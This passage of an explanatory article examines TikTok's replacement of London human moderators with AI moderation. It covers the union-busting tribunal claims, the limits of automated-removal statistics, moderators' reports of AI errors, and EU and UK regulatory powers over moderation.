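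TikTok could easily have known who supported the union. The four had shared union messages on Lark, the company's internal messaging service, and some staff used union banners as their profile pictures. They also wore union merchandise in the office. One of the four, Lynda Ouazar, said she had been a top performer and that managers began to call her "problematic" and "underperforming" only after she joined the union. Such a change in her appraisals would support her claim, though a real decline in her work could also explain it.

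In one respect the analysts may have an easier case than the moderators. British law forbids an employer to select people for redundancy because of union activity while keeping others in similar jobs. The analysts can compare themselves with colleagues who were offered the new posts, but the moderators have no such comparison if TikTok closed their entire operation. The analysts' case also raises the question of whether the AI team was really new. If its work was as similar to the old work as Foxglove says, TikTok will find it harder to explain the dismissals by a change in technology.

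### What a ruling could settle

A tribunal could decide why TikTok dismissed these seven people. It could hear managers under oath and order the company to produce documents, which neither Foxglove nor a journalist can do. The first case might also require it to examine why TikTok closed moderation in London. That ruling could matter to hundreds of others, although it would not automatically give them compensation.

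The case will not decide whether AI moderates well. Whether TikTok acted against the union is a separate question from whether its software works or the cuts made the app less safe. A tribunal might look at the company's tests, but only to find out whether managers believed in them when they made the cuts.

The cases may also end without a ruling. Many employment claims end in a private settlement, and Wootton-Cane noted that TikTok might choose to negotiate one. The former employees could then receive money without a finding on why they lost their jobs.

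Neither case appears to have produced a published judgment by early December 2026. On 12 November, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) still described the dismissed workers as fighting back. No tribunal has yet tested the allegation of union-busting or TikTok's explanation.

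## Whether AI review makes TikTok less safe

Foxglove was arguing for human moderators months before TikTok announced the London cuts. In January 2025 it sent written evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which was investigating social media's role in the riots of summer 2024. The evidence called content moderation the "single most vital, under-resourced and under-regulated job" in the digital economy. Foxglove wrote that platforms will need moderators for the foreseeable future because they review what is too complicated or too gruesome for automated tools. The committee cited this evidence in its July 2025 report, *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms*, but the passage that Foxglove highlighted was about algorithms that promote harmful posts, not moderators.

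After the cuts, Foxglove's press release on the first legal claim included a statement that it is reckless to jeopardise public safety in order to "union bust". Dark does not appear to have commented publicly in 2025 or 2026 on AI replacing TikTok's moderators.

### The argument in steps

The argument starts from the fact that some posts break the rules only in context, for example because a harmless-looking word is a slur in one dialect. Software misjudges such posts more often than a person who knows the language and the place. If a platform employs fewer experienced moderators, fewer people can correct these mistakes, and more harmful videos reach users.

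TikTok accepts part of this. In 2025 a spokesperson said that its moderators increasingly handle tasks that are "context-heavy but have lower prevalence". The two sides disagree about how often current software gets such videos wrong, and whether the remaining moderators can deal with the ones it can't judge. Even if the software is worse at slang, it could still reduce the total amount of harmful material users see by catching more violations of other kinds.

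Platforms this large can't do without automation. Foxglove itself wrote that Meta had about 15,000 moderators, while users uploaded about 350 million photos a day to Facebook alone. That is more than 23,000 photos per moderator per day, or one every 1.2 seconds in an eight-hour shift without breaks. Foxglove concluded that Facebook may have become too big to moderate safely and that governments should break up such companies. But as long as they stay this big, software has to make most of the decisions, and the practical question is how many people should check those decisions and what they need to know.

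Foxglove's main example of a platform cutting these people is X, formerly Twitter. It wrote that Elon Musk fired 80 percent of the trust and safety team after he bought the company in 2022, and that too few were left to keep the platform safe during the riots. Blackwell (2025) writes in *Content Moderation Futures* that the immediate cut was nearly a third of the team, and that the average share of hate speech on the platform quadrupled in the weeks after the takeover. That increase fits Foxglove's argument, but Musk also restored more than 6,000 banned accounts, which could have increased hate speech even without job cuts.

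### Outsourcing as a separate cause

Carroll reported that TikTok also moved some of the London work abroad, which could make the app less safe for a different reason. A contractor's employee in another country might miss a piece of British slang, a human error that better software might have caught. Better training for that employee wouldn't help with a harmful video that the software lets through without human review. So if British users saw more harmful videos after the closure, that alone would not show that AI was responsible.

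Jacobs reports in *TikTok boss defends AI use as over 400 content moderator jobs* that TikTok told the committee its plan also involved more closely localised teams. Such teams could improve the review of some videos, because the London office also reviewed material in languages other than English. It is harder to see how closing that office would bring moderators closer to British users.

### What the removal figures measure

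TikTok often cites the automated share of removals, the percentage of removed videos that software took down. The reported figure has risen quickly. #TheAlpha Newsletter's *AI vs. Humans*, a weak source, put it at 80 percent in February 2025. In November 2025, Sky News reported that TikTok removed around 85 percent of content that broke its rules without human involvement. Elton put the share at more than 97 percent of over 188 million videos for the second quarter of 2026.

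Some of the increase may come from a change in definition. The 85 percent covers removals without human involvement, but Elton writes that the 97 percent were removed "using automated detection technologies", which could include videos that software found and a moderator then took down. Automation probably also increased, since TikTok's disclosures for the European Union show that 94.1 percent of removals in the first half of 2026 happened without human review.

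The remaining 3 percent of the 188 million videos still amounts to about 5.6 million in three months, or roughly 62,000 a day. Moderators also watch many videos that break no rule, and removal figures don't count those videos.

The main problem with using the automated share to judge safety is that it covers only videos that TikTok removed. It leaves out missed violations, which are posts that break the rules and stay up. Suppose users upload 1,000 videos that break the rules. The invented numbers below show what could happen to those videos before TikTok cuts its moderators and in two possible outcomes afterwards.

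| | Removed by software | Removed by moderators | Automated share | Missed violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 680 | 120 | 85% | 200 |
| After, with much better software | 873 | 27 | 97% | 100 |
| After, with unchanged software | 679 | 21 | 97% | 300 |

The automated share rises from 85 to 97 percent in both outcomes, so that figure alone cannot show whether missed violations rose or fell. They fall by half if the software improves. If the software is unchanged, they rise by half, and the automated share goes up only because moderators remove fewer videos.

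The automated share also doesn't account for wrongful removals, in which a platform takes down a post that breaks no rule. Software that deleted thousands of harmless videos would raise the share. The share also gives a video that ten people saw the same weight as one that a million people saw.

To estimate how many violations it misses, TikTok would have to check a random sample of videos and record how many people had watched each one. To compare software with human moderators, it could give both the same videos and have reviewers judge the decisions without knowing which ones the software had made.

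TikTok says it tests its systems. Its policy director, Ali Law, told Sky News that new technology must match or exceed the results of existing moderation, and that the company introduces it gradually and under human oversight. This standard is sensible, but a model could meet it and still have a serious weakness. If one kind of coded language made up 1 percent of violations, a model could miss all of it and still outperform moderators overall. TikTok would need to publish results by language and type of violation to rule this out, but Law gave MPs no results.

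### Reports of errors

People who work with the software make the most specific complaints about it. Bloomberg interviewed 13 moderators from several companies in 2025, and 12 of them said that the AI tools they had to use made their work harder. The Malaysian newspaper The Star republished the report as *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*.

One of them, "Kevin", reviewed videos from sub-Saharan Africa for a TikTok contractor and estimated that the AI failed up to 70 percent of the time. In a video of a speeding car, it might mark the fuel gauge instead of the speedometer, or it might estimate a young child's age as 17. Zhanerke Kadenova, who worked for a contractor in Kazakhstan that served an unnamed big technology company, said the AI's suggestions were wrong about 80 percent of the time and that she and her colleagues no longer looked at them.

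Both numbers are personal estimates, and they don't measure the error rate of the whole system, because moderators mostly see the videos that the software could not decide on, where it can be expected to do badly. If 5 percent of videos reached a moderator and the software was wrong about 70 percent of those, these mistakes would amount to 3.5 percent of all videos, and the moderators would correct most of them. But the estimates do suggest that in 2025 the software was still a poor substitute for people on difficult videos.

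Other examples in the article are more useful because they show what context the software lacked. A moderator of Dutch videos for TikTok said the software could not handle the different dialects of Flemish. Others said that AI recognised skimpy underwear reliably but made no exception for people standing near water, and that it might detect a bare breast without applying the rule that allows breastfeeding. Several worried most about adults who groom children. These adults use innocent-sounding phrases such as "Let's party" to lure a child to another app, and put an X between the letters once a platform recognises the phrase.

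Software can learn such tricks, but usually someone has to notice them first. "Peter", a Nigerian moderator, reported slurs that the AI had missed, and his company's system later began to recognise a derogatory word in Hausa. Mike Pappas, who runs a company that sells AI moderation, said people are needed to point out when an ordinary word has become a slur. If a platform dismisses these people, its accuracy may not drop immediately, because the software has already learned from them, but errors could build up as the language changes.

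Researchers have found similar weaknesses. CAIS's *Support for the Workforce of TikTok’s Trust & Safety Department* (2025) is a statement that three German researchers wrote for a strike meeting in Berlin that July, in support of the strikers. It draws on their study of five million decisions by commercial moderation tools. The tools often missed implied hate speech, and they wrongly flagged both replies to hate speech and slurs that minorities had reclaimed. The statement gives no error rates and doesn't compare the tools with human moderators. TikTok's own models may also perform differently from the commercial tools in the study.

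Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who had spent about a year reviewing research on moderation by large language models, told Hendrix (2025) in *Considering the Human Rights Impacts of LLM Content Moderation* that it was still too risky to let the models remove posts automatically. Although they might be expected to handle implied meaning better, she thought they would too often remove acceptable posts and leave harmful ones up. Minorities would suffer most, she said, because platforms already silence them more often and they are more often targets of abuse. Protests and sudden crises are also hard for the models because the training data contains few similar examples. Wisniak saw more promise in using them to explain removals to users or speed up appeals.

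All of this evidence dates from 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since then, so it doesn't establish how many mistakes TikTok's systems make at the end of 2026. But TikTok decided on the London cuts in the summer of 2025, so the findings are relevant to whether the software was ready then. Soon after the announcement, a TikTok spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company's use of AI to support moderation was "still in very early stages" and that new technology had to meet "firm quality benchmarks" before TikTok used it.

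### TikTok's answers on context and trauma

Law told Sky News in November 2025 that the newer models understand context better. He said older ones could recognise a knife, but newer ones can distinguish a cooking video from a violent attack. This would be an improvement, preventing both missed violations and wrongful removals. But it is a fairly easy case, because the kitchen and the food are visible. A joke in a Flemish dialect or a new code word for drugs may come with no comparable clues, so the example does not answer the moderators' main objection.

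Some of the criticism of TikTok was also weak. Committee chair Chi Onwurah said that AI "just isn't reliable or safe enough" for this work, based partly on reports of chatbots that had given people advice on suicide. Giving harmful advice is a different kind of failure from making a wrong decision about a video.

TikTok's strongest argument may be that automation protects moderators, and Foxglove has provided some of the best evidence for it. In one of Foxglove's cases in Kenya, a doctor who headed the mental health services at the country's largest hospital assessed 144 Facebook moderators. He or she diagnosed all of them with severe post-traumatic stress disorder and considered the work to be the main cause. These moderators were part of a lawsuit and worked for a Facebook contractor, so the result can't be applied directly to TikTok's staff. But Foxglove itself wrote that looking at traumatising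 material is "the core function" of the job. If that is right, every such video that software correctly removes spares someone from watching it.

This is a good reason to use software to remove graphic videos, particularly copies of known ones, which it can identify reliably. It is less clearly a reason to dismiss moderators. A company could let software remove the worst material and keep its staff for videos that are hard to judge but not gruesome. It could also use AI to show moderators disturbing images in black and white, which researchers say is easier on their mental health. Or it could use AI to give each moderator videos that suit their cultural knowledge, as TikTok says it can.

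Outsourcing weakens the argument further, because the remaining graphic videos go to someone else, who often has less support. Kevin had worked with the AI for more than a year and still told Bloomberg, "We are depressed. Real depression." He also had to correct the software's mistakes, which took time away from more urgent videos.

### What regulators can require

European Union law guarantees some human involvement in moderation, but only after a user complains about a decision. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms may not decide these complaints by automated means alone, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions. People who reported a post that the platform left up can also complain, so the process can help correct missed violations as well as wrongful removals.

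The law does not require a person to make the first decision, and it sets no minimum number of moderators. The staff who handle complaints may work for a contractor. However, platforms must publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, and the largest platforms, including TikTok, must break these down by official EU language. This could show whether the software does worse in languages with fewer speakers. But if a company bases its error rate on successful appeals, the figure will leave out harmful videos that nobody reported.

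In its codes of practice, Britain's Ofcom tells large platforms to give moderation enough resources and train their moderators, but it doesn't specify how many moderators they need. Section 100 of the Online Safety Act also lets Ofcom require any information it needs for its online safety work, and it used this power on TikTok, Meta and X in February 2026. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026), the notices covered six kinds of information, including user numbers, moderation and British users' appeals. Ofcom also asked how many users had been exposed to harmful content, which is much closer to a measure of safety than the share of removals that are automated.

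The three companies challenged Ofcom in court. TikTok argued that Ofcom was bypassing a separate system of transparency reports that has its own safeguards (Stanciuc, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*, 2026). Ofcom replied that it needed the data to judge whether the new rules were working, and that it had already narrowed its request. The High Court dismissed the challenge on 30 October 2026. TikTok said it was considering the judgment (The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety*, 2026).

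Even with this power, Ofcom may find it hard to judge the effect of the London cuts. TikTok completed them at the end of 2025, before it received the notice, so Ofcom would also need data from earlier periods to compare. The exposure figures will depend on how TikTok finds harmful videos. If it counts only those that its software or users flagged, the figures will again omit any video that both missed.

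The public may not see the data Ofcom collects through its information notices either. The judges said the notices serve Ofcom's own purposes, while the transparency reports are meant for publication, and that publishing data from the notices might not be lawful. Ofcom could still act on the data, and it can fine a company up to 10 percent of its global turnover for the most serious breaches of the Act. It already has an open investigation into TikTok over child safety.
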